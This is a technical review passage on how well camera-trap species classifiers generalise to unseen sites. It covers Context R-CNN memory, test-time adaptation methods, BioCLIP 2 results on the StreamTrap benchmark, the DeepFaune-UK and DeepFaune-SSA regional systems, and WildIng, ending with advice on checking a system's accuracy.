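### A memory of the camera's other pictures

Context R-CNN keeps a separate answer for each animal in each frame, but consults other frames before giving it. The system builds on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes boxes and then classifies their contents. It adds a memory between these two stages:

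1. A fixed detector processes the camera's other frames and stores a numerical description of the highest-scoring box in each, with its position, date and time.
2. For each box in the current frame, the system measures how relevant every stored description is.
3. It takes a weighted average of the stored descriptions, in which the relevant ones count most.
4. It adds the result to the description of the current box, then names the species.

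The weighting step is called attention. Let $a$ be the description of the current box and $b_j$ the $j$th description in memory. The weight of that memory is

$$w_j=\frac{\exp\!\big(k(a)\cdot q(b_j)/(T\sqrt d)\big)}{\sum_l \exp\!\big(k(a)\cdot q(b_l)/(T\sqrt d)\big)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ are learned transformations, $d$ is the length of their output (2,048 numbers), and $T$ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. If three memories have values of 4, 2 and 0 inside the exponential, their weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A clear picture of a warthog from last week can therefore strongly influence how the system reads a blurred one today.

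The memory can hold 8,500 descriptions, enough for a month at one camera, and needs no species labels from the new site. Beery and colleagues tested the system only at cameras held out of training. mAP rose from 37.9 to 55.9 on Snapshot Serengeti, with gains for every species, and from 56.8 to 76.3 on Caltech Camera Traps.

The Serengeti experiments also show how much depends on a long history:

| Information available for each box | mAP |
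|---|---|
| That box alone | 37.9 |
| Other boxes in the same frame | 44.9 |
| Three neighbouring frames | 46.4 |
| Memory of one minute | 50.3 |
| Memory of one day | 52.5 |
| Memory of one week | 54.1 |
| Memory of one month | 55.6 |
| One month plus three neighbouring frames | 55.9 |

Seven points came from comparing animals within a single picture, which makes sense because animals often appear in single-species groups. A one-minute memory gained 12.4 points, compared with 17.7 for a one-month memory, so much of the benefit is available from the first burst, although pictures from later weeks add to it. The memory includes frames from before and after the current one, so these scores apply to a team processing a full memory card, not to a camera that sends live alerts.

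Keeping empty pictures in the memory helped. Storing only boxes from pictures with animals lowered mAP from 55.6 to 53.9. With the empty pictures included, the system could learn that a certain rock was always there and stop reporting it as an animal.

Relying on memory can also spread a mistake from one picture to others. The team checked the 100 most confident detections in pictures labelled "empty" and found three false ones. All three showed the same tree, which the system had called a giraffe. The other 97 were animals that the annotators had missed, which suggests that label errors made the measured gain somewhat too small.

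These results cannot be ranked against iWildCam scores, because mAP measures performance on a different task. They also do not show how much the memory narrowed the gap between seen and new cameras, because the main comparison has no scores for seen cameras.

### Adapting to a few unlabelled pictures

Retraining a model for every new camera would be impractical for a project with hundreds of them. A more practical option is test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model slightly using a few unlabelled pictures from the site. Koh and colleagues considered iWildCam suitable for this because all pictures from one camera share a location, background and angle.

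Most such methods for iWildCam rehearse the adjustment during training:

1. Choose a training camera and draw a few of its pictures without their labels.
2. Adapt the model to those pictures.
3. Test the adapted model on other, labelled pictures from the same camera.
4. Change the model so that the adaptation in step 2 would have worked better.

At a new camera, the model performs only the adaptation step. The general approach comes from *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020), or ARM. The three versions of ARM had macro F1 scores of 28.6, 27.4 and 23.7 at unseen iWildCam cameras, all below the 31.0 from standard training.

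Zhong, Chi and colleagues (*Meta-DMoE*, 2022) suspected that a single model could not learn enough from so many different cameras. They divided the training cameras into ten groups and trained an expert network on each. All ten experts process 24 pictures from a new camera, and another network combines their internal features. A "student" network is then adjusted slightly so that its own features move closer to the combined ones, and the student alone classifies the remaining pictures. The method scored 34.0 with ten experts and 30.6 with two.

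MABN, from *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (2023), changes far less of the network. A ResNet-50 repeatedly standardizes its internal features, then multiplies each by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$. MABN adjusts only these scales and shifts, using 12 pictures. Since the pictures have no labels, it adjusts them so that the network produces similar representations of two altered versions of the same picture.

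Later methods start from CLIP. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VDPG, which leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged. VDPG turns 16 pictures from the new camera into a "prompt", a set of vectors that guides how added layers process CLIP's features. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces L2C, which adds a small parallel network that learns directly from the pictures, because CLIP's features may miss details that matter for camera traps.

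Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026), in *Proposal2Adapter*, use the new pictures to generate changes to CLIP's weights directly. To keep the changes small, they write each one as a product of two narrow matrices,

$$M(c)=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,U(c)\,V(c)^{\top}$$

where $c$ is a code computed from a picture, $r$ is the width of the matrices and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A weight matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries, but with $r=16$ the two narrow matrices have only 24,576. The better of their two versions averages the codes of all the pictures and then generates one change. The other generates a change for each picture and averages the changes, which preserves information about how the pictures differ.

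| Method | Network | Pictures from the new camera | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | ResNet-50 | 0 | 31.0 |
| Meta-DMoE | ResNet-50 | 24 | 34.0 |
| MABN | ResNet-50 | 12 | 38.3 |
| Standard training | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0 | 35.2 |
| VDPG | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16 | 30.1 |
| L2C | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16 | 35.2 |
| Proposal2Adapter | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16 | 39.2 |
| FLYP, single model | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0 | 41.9 |
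| Proposal2Adapter | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 16 | 44.9 |
| VDPG | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 16 | 46.5 |
| L2C | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 16 | 48.6 |

Proposal2Adapter's ViT-L/14 score comes from the version that averages the changes. On ViT-B/16, that version scored 37.8, and the 1.4-point difference between the two versions is within the variation between runs.

### How much of the gain comes from the new pictures?

The scores in the table combine the effects of the new pictures and a different training procedure. For MABN, the two effects can be separated. The ResNet-50 scored 31.3 after ordinary training and 36.8 after MABN's training, before processing any pictures from the new camera. Adapting to the 12 pictures raised this to 38.3. So 5.5 of the 7 points came from the training procedure, and adaptation added the other 1.5, which is about as much as scores vary between seeds. Adapting to pictures from the wrong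 camera lowered the score to 33.3, so the adjustment is specific to the site.

The wrong-camera test had a larger effect on Proposal2Adapter, lowering its score by 23.5 points. That drop is a poor measure of how much the right pictures help, because the model always had matching pictures in training and so wasn't trained to work without them. A fairer comparison is with standard training of the same CLIP network, which Proposal2Adapter beat by 4.0 points.

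Proposal2Adapter still kept 97% of its score with four pictures instead of 16, and 87% with one. The one-picture score, about 34.0, is slightly below that of standard training.

Some methods that use no pictures from the new camera do nearly as well or better. AutoFT, which uses labelled pictures from the validation cameras to design its loss, scored 38.3 on ViT-B/16, 0.9 points below Proposal2Adapter. With a larger CLIP model, its best score was 52.0, higher than any in the table, though that model also used larger images and weight averaging. Adaptation also doesn't remove the gap between seen and unseen cameras. VDPG scored 60.2 at seen cameras and 46.5 at unseen ones, and a point of that 46.5 came from pretraining on unlabelled pictures from other cameras.

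It is also unclear whether the new pictures help a model by showing the background and lighting or by showing which animals are common at the site. Most cameras record few species, so 16 pictures may reveal much of the site's mix of species. Researchers could test this by adapting a model using only empty pictures from the new camera and measuring how much of the gain remains.

The choice of pictures may matter in the field too. *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* describes adapting a model soon after installing a camera, but its experiment uses 12 pictures chosen at random from everything the camera took. The first 12 pictures at a real site could be two bursts of the same deer, or show only moving grass. A team that waits for a full memory card can avoid this by sampling at random.

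### Place, time and the family tree of species

A biologist who sees a spotted cat in a picture from Africa can rule out a jaguar. In *Reviving the Context*, Pahuja, Tu and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a neural network such knowledge with COSMO, a method that represents the training data as a knowledge graph. The graph consists of linked facts such as "this picture shows an ocelot", "this picture comes from these coordinates" and "ocelots belong to the cat family".

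COSMO turns each item in the graph into a vector and scores a possible fact by multiplying the vectors entry by entry:

$$\psi(h,r,t)=\sum_i h_i\,r_i\,t_i$$

For example, $h$ could be a picture, $r$ the relation "shows" and $t$ a species. Suppose the picture's vector is (0.9, 0.2) and the relation's is (1, 2). An ocelot with vector (1.0, 0.1) scores 0.94 and a grey fox with vector (0.1, 1.0) scores 0.49, so the model predicts "ocelot". During training, the network also learns to predict a picture's coordinates and hour, which shapes the features it extracts. At a new site, COSMO uses only the picture.

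Pahuja and colleagues report accuracy instead of macro F1, averaged over three runs with a ResNet-50.

| Training information | Accuracy on validation cameras | Accuracy on test cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 63.2% | 68.8% |
| With taxonomy | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| With location | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| With time | 64.7% | 71.1% |
| With taxonomy and location | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| With all three | 65.0% | 71.5% |

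Adding location raised accuracy by 5.7 points over the same model without it, although coordinates were available for only 67% of the images. But the original WILDS baseline had an accuracy of 71.6%, so the gain over standard training is 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points between COSMO's runs. A team that used validation accuracy to decide what information to add would have chosen taxonomy with location, which got 70.4% at the test cameras, slightly less than the baseline.

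Accuracy is a poor guide on iWildCam, but two other results suggest that the extra information was useful. For species with at most 100 training images, the version with location was right 19.0% of the time, compared with 16.3% for standard training. Adding taxonomy also made the remaining mistakes slightly less likely to be confusions between distantly related animals.

Giving the network the coordinates and time directly, during both training and testing, worked very badly, with 39.6% accuracy at the test cameras. Pahuja and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Exact coordinates can identify a training camera more reliably than its background does, so a network can use them to memorize which animals live there.

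## How well do current systems work at sites they have never seen?

In tests from 2026, two regional systems labelled about 90% of pictures correctly at sites outside their training data. BioCLIP 2, a general model for identifying living things, did equally well at some cameras but much worse at many others. Each test was easier than real use in some way, for example because it left out rare species or empty pictures.

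### BioCLIP 2 at 546 cameras

In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) further trained a large CLIP model on 214 million pictures of animals, plants and other organisms, captioned with their scientific and common names. Most of the pictures came from citizen scientists and museums, and only about 618,000 are known to be from camera traps. On five camera-trap test sets, the new model's average zero-shot accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 29.5% for the CLIP model it started from.

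Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2 on many more cameras. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, covers 546 cameras from 17 public datasets. Each camera has more than 1,000 usable pictures taken over at least six months. They cropped each picture to the animal and divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers for each species, averaged over species and then over periods.

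Without any training on StreamTrap, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3%, against 72.3% for CLIP. BioCLIP 2 scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. A team at one of the 161 could probably use the model as it is, but has no easy way to know that in advance. The model's confidence was generally higher at cameras where it was more accurate, but with many exceptions.

These scores depend on favorable test conditions. The model chose only among species known to occur at each camera. Jeon and colleagues also kept only pictures in which MegaDetector had found an animal with at least 80% confidence, and left out species with fewer than ten pictures in a period. They relaxed two of these conditions on ten randomly chosen cameras, where BioCLIP 2 had scored 82.5%. Including the rare species lowered its score to 73.1%. Making it choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark, instead of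 only the local species, lowered it to 37.8%.

Some of the 546 cameras may also have contributed pictures to BioCLIP 2's training data. The 618,000 camera-trap pictures in that data came from GBIF, an international archive of biodiversity records, while StreamTrap's came from lila.science, but the same project can contribute to both. Gu and colleagues removed exact and near copies of their own test pictures from the training data, but this does not remove other pictures from the same cameras. Researchers could settle this by matching the two collections camera by camera, then comparing scores at cameras that do and do not appear in the training data.

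### When training on local pictures makes the model worse

An obvious remedy for a model that does poorly at a site is to fine-tune it on labelled pictures from that site. Jeon and colleagues tested this on 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot scores. After each period, they fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled pictures so far, then tested it on pictures from the next period.

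| Model | Average balanced accuracy, 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, zero-shot | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past periods | 53.2% |
| Improved recipe, past periods | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe, training pictures from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score at all 20 cameras. One reason is that each camera photographs some species far more often than others. Across StreamTrap, a camera's two most common species make up about 71% of its pictures on average. Those two have about 4,500 pictures combined, while the two rarest have about 49. A network fine-tuned on such data can lower its loss by favouring the common species, and it may lose its ability to recognize the others.

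The scores at five of the 20 cameras suggest an extreme version of this. They were exactly 25.0%, 33.3% or 50.0%, which are the scores a model would get by giving the same answer to every picture if four, three or two species were present, respectively.

The other reason is that the species and scenery change over time. Jeon and colleagues measured the change in species by adding up how much each species' share of the pictures changed from one period to the next. If zebras fall from 80% to 30% and impalas rise from 20% to 70%, the total is 1.0 out of a possible 2. The total averaged 0.77 at one example camera and 0.12 at another. If a species is absent during training, fine-tuning teaches the network not to predict it, but the species may become common a month later.

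Change over time is only part of the problem. When Jeon and colleagues gave the model training pictures from every period, ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than no fine-tuning at 214 of the 546 cameras.

Their improved recipe combines two existing methods. The first, balanced softmax, changes the loss to

$$-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{\eta_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{\eta_c}}$$

where $\eta_c$ is the network's score for species $c$, $n_c$ is the number of training pictures of that species, and $y$ is the correct species. Suppose a camera has 900 training pictures of impalas and 10 of aardvarks. If the network gives both species the same score, the formula gives "impala" a probability of 900/910, or 0.99. The counts already express how common impalas are, so the network has no need to build that into its scores. On new pictures the counts are left out, and equal scores mean equal probabilities.

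The second method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them, in the same narrow-matrix form that Proposal2Adapter uses. This limits how much the network can forget. On another sample of 20 cameras, with training pictures from every period, ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.9%. Balanced softmax alone scored 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%.

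The recipe helped mainly where BioCLIP 2 had been weak. In the test on future periods, it added 16 points on average at the eight cameras that had started at about 70% or lower. The average for the other twelve hardly changed, partly because a camera that starts at 98% has little room to improve. Five of those twelve got worse.

The choice of score also favours the recipe, because balanced accuracy counts every species equally, as balanced softmax does. At a camera where the same two species make up most of the pictures all year, ordinary fine-tuning would probably look less harmful if judged by the share of pictures it classified correctly.

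### Deciding when to update

With training pictures from every period, the recipe beat zero-shot BioCLIP 2 at 474 of the 546 cameras. At six of the other 72, it scored more than ten points lower. Jeon and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences between the training and test pictures from the same camera, such as one set being mostly daytime and the other mostly night.

Updating a model once, early on, may not be enough. At eight cameras that had run for more than a year, Jeon and colleagues stopped updating the model at different stages and tested it on later pictures. It scored 76.2% with no local training, 73.1% when updates stopped after a quarter of the periods, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three-quarters. The test pictures differed at each stage, so part of the rise may come from easier test periods.

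Updating a model can also make it worse. Jeon and colleagues collected cases in which updating the model after one period would have improved its score on the next, and an equal number in which it would have lowered it. Skipping a helpful update gave a score of 64.6% instead of 89.6%, and making a harmful one gave 65.3% instead of 86.2%. They tried to predict whether an update would help, using either the model's confidence or how unfamiliar the new pictures looked. Both methods were right slightly less than half the time, no better than chance.

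Three other techniques could close much of the gap between training on past periods and training on all periods: raising the scores of species that were rare or absent in training, averaging the new weights with the original ones, and going back to a model from an earlier period. Choosing the best technique for each of 50 cameras raised the score from 79.8% to 86.7%. But Jeon and colleagues used labels from the future test pictures to make these choices, so the gain is an upper limit on what a field team could expect.

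### Regional systems in Britain and Africa

Regional systems are trained to recognize the animals of one part of the world. Fergus developed DeepFaune-UK by fine-tuning DeepFaune, a classifier of European wildlife, on 28 British classes, and compared two versions of it with other models. Version 1.2 started from an older release of DeepFaune, and version 1.3 from the latest one. All the systems in the comparison first detect the animal and then classify it.

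The test pictures came from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science archive. After removing sequences that overlapped with the training archive, Fergus had 20,212 pictures of 14 species and empty scenes. They came from 51 known contributors, plus some sequences with no contributor listed. The exact cameras are not recorded, so contributors stand in for sites. Some contributors had also supplied training pictures, so Fergus reported separate results for the 26 who apparently had not, judging by exact copies.

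The models use different labels, which greatly affects their scores. DeepFaune labels both red and grey squirrels "squirrel", for example, and SpeciesNet may give a family name when its confidence in the species is low. Fergus therefore scored the models once on exact species and once on the broader groups that DeepFaune uses.

| Model | Exact species, all pictures | Broader groups, all pictures | Broader groups, 26 separate contributors |
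|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

DeepFaune-UK's large lead on exact species comes mostly from regional training, which gave it the right labels for Britain. When broader groups count as correct, the European model it came from does just as well. The 0.8-point difference between version 1.3 and DeepFaune 1.5.0 is well within the uncertainty from having only 51 known contributors. Regional training did not make the system better at recognizing animals in new places.

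The version 1.2 recipe also needed few training pictures. With 4,270 crops, about 150 per class, it scored 88.7% on the broader groups, compared with 87.9% using all 42,719. Training on the smaller set took 22 minutes on one graphics processor. The starting model had already been trained on European wildlife, so a team working with very different animals might need more crops.

Version 1.3 had a macro F1 of 0.994 on held-out crops from Fergus's own archive. This score is not directly comparable with the 90.6% above, which is an accuracy and also counts the detector's mistakes. On the outside pictures, macro F1 for exact species was 0.786. Much of the drop from 0.994 comes from red squirrel and muntjac (a small deer), which have three pictures each and both scored zero. The other twelve species average about 0.92.

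Fergus also developed and tested DeepFaune-SSA, the African system that named the right species in 90.1% of pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The test covered 26 of its 33 classes. Accuracy was similar in all three countries, between 89.4% and 91.3%, even though the habitats varied between savanna, desert and woodland. Its macro F1 fell from 0.991 on held-out crops from its own archive to 0.902 on the outside pictures.

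SpeciesNet's 53.0% on the same pictures understates how well it recognizes animals. For about another 32% of them, it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Such a label would be little use to a ranger waiting for an alert about one species, but it could help a biologist sort a large collection.

### False sightings and missing species

A classifier can average 90% and still fail completely on the species that matter most. DeepFaune-UK was built partly to distinguish protected red squirrels from invasive grey ones, but it labelled all three pictures of red squirrels as grey. Version 1.3 also labelled 242 pictures as muntjac, but none of them showed muntjac and most showed roe deer.

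The African system made a similar mistake when it labelled 76 pictures of aardvarks as giant pangolins, a threatened species that did not occur in the test data. A longer species list gives a model more possible wrong labels at a site where most of those species are absent.

Empty pictures cause false sightings too. DeepFaune-UK gave an animal label to 848 of 2,857 empty pictures, or 30%, compared with 11% for DeepFaune and 7% for SpeciesNet. At least five of the 48 that Fergus checked did show an animal that the labels had missed. But in most cases the detector had mistaken background for an animal, and the classifier had no "empty" class to reject it. The system in the African test uses the same detector, but it was tested only on pictures labelled with an animal, so its 90.1% does not reflect these false alarms.

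Scores from these tests are not directly comparable with the macro F1 of about 50 that the best models reach on iWildCam. That benchmark has 182 classes, many of them rare, and most entries don't use a detector. The British test has 14 species, and the African one used at most 1,000 pictures per class from each country. StreamTrap excludes rare species and supplies a list of local species. The systems were also trained on different data. A fair comparison would require running them on the same pictures with the same labels and metric.

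### From Africa to North America

A model used on a new continent may have to name animals that were not in its training data. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) trained several models on Snapshot Serengeti and tested them on images from the cameras in the 2018 Southwest study. Most of the animals differ between the two places, so a model can succeed only by matching pictures with words.

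WildIng first has a chatbot write several short descriptions of each species. It compares each picture directly with those descriptions, using Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP built for longer texts. It also has another model, LLaVA, describe the animal in the picture, and compares that text with the species descriptions. It then averages the two results. Only a small network that adjusts LLaVA's descriptions is trained on the Serengeti pictures.

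The table keeps the original division of the Southwest cameras into cis-locations, which supplied training pictures in 2018, and trans-locations, which did not.

| Model | Camera-trap training | Accuracy at cis-locations | Accuracy at trans-locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Long-CLIP | None | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| CLIP with an added layer (adapter) | Serengeti | 27.5% | 16.2% |
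| WildCLIP-LwF | Serengeti | 43.7% | 40.2% |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| WildIng | Southwest | 84.1% | 75.8% |
| WildCLIP | Southwest | 91.7% | 84.5% |

The CLIP model with an adapter scored 84.8% on new Serengeti pictures. In the Southwest it did worse than CLIP with no camera-trap training, so training on African animals had made it worse at recognizing others. WildIng avoided this, but at the trans-locations it scored only 2.4 points higher than Long-CLIP with no camera-trap training. Training on local pictures helped far more than any method of transferring knowledge from Africa.

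WildIng also depends heavily on how the species are described. Its score at the cis-locations was 50.1% with descriptions from ChatGPT and below 30% with those from three other language models.

Part of the gap measured in the original Southwest study in 2018 may have arisen because pictures from the trans-locations are harder to classify, not because those cameras supplied no training images. The models trained on the Serengeti had no training images from either group of cameras, yet all of them did worse at the trans-locations. CLIP and Long-CLIP also did worse there, by almost five points. Scores this low are only a rough guide, so one cannot subtract five points from the 2018 gap.

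WildIng's general-purpose components are small and old by the standards of 2026. Neither Santamaria and colleagues nor Jeon and Fergus tested the large multimodal models now available, so their results do not show how well these models would identify animals at a new site.

### Checking a system before relying on it

Accuracy varies so much from camera to camera that a team needs to run its own test. The team can label a random sample of triggers from the new site, counting each burst once. If a system is right on 85 of 100 triggers, its true accuracy is probably between 77% and 91%. A team that runs many cameras should spread the sample across them. If such a team trains its own model, it should test on some cameras whose images were all left out of training.

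The team should break the results down by species. A sample of 100 triggers may contain no rare animals, so the team should also check every picture that the system labels as a rare species. This check would have exposed the 242 false muntjacs, but not the red squirrels labelled as grey. To find missed animals, the team has to look through pictures labelled as the species most easily confused with them.

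If the system does badly, its list of possible species is worth checking before fine-tuning. Removing animals that could not live in the area may prevent many errors, but the list should keep those that could plausibly arrive.

A team that fine-tunes a model should set aside its most recent pictures for testing and compare the new model with the original on them. If the original does better, the team can keep using it and try again after labelling more pictures, especially of rarer species and from other seasons.
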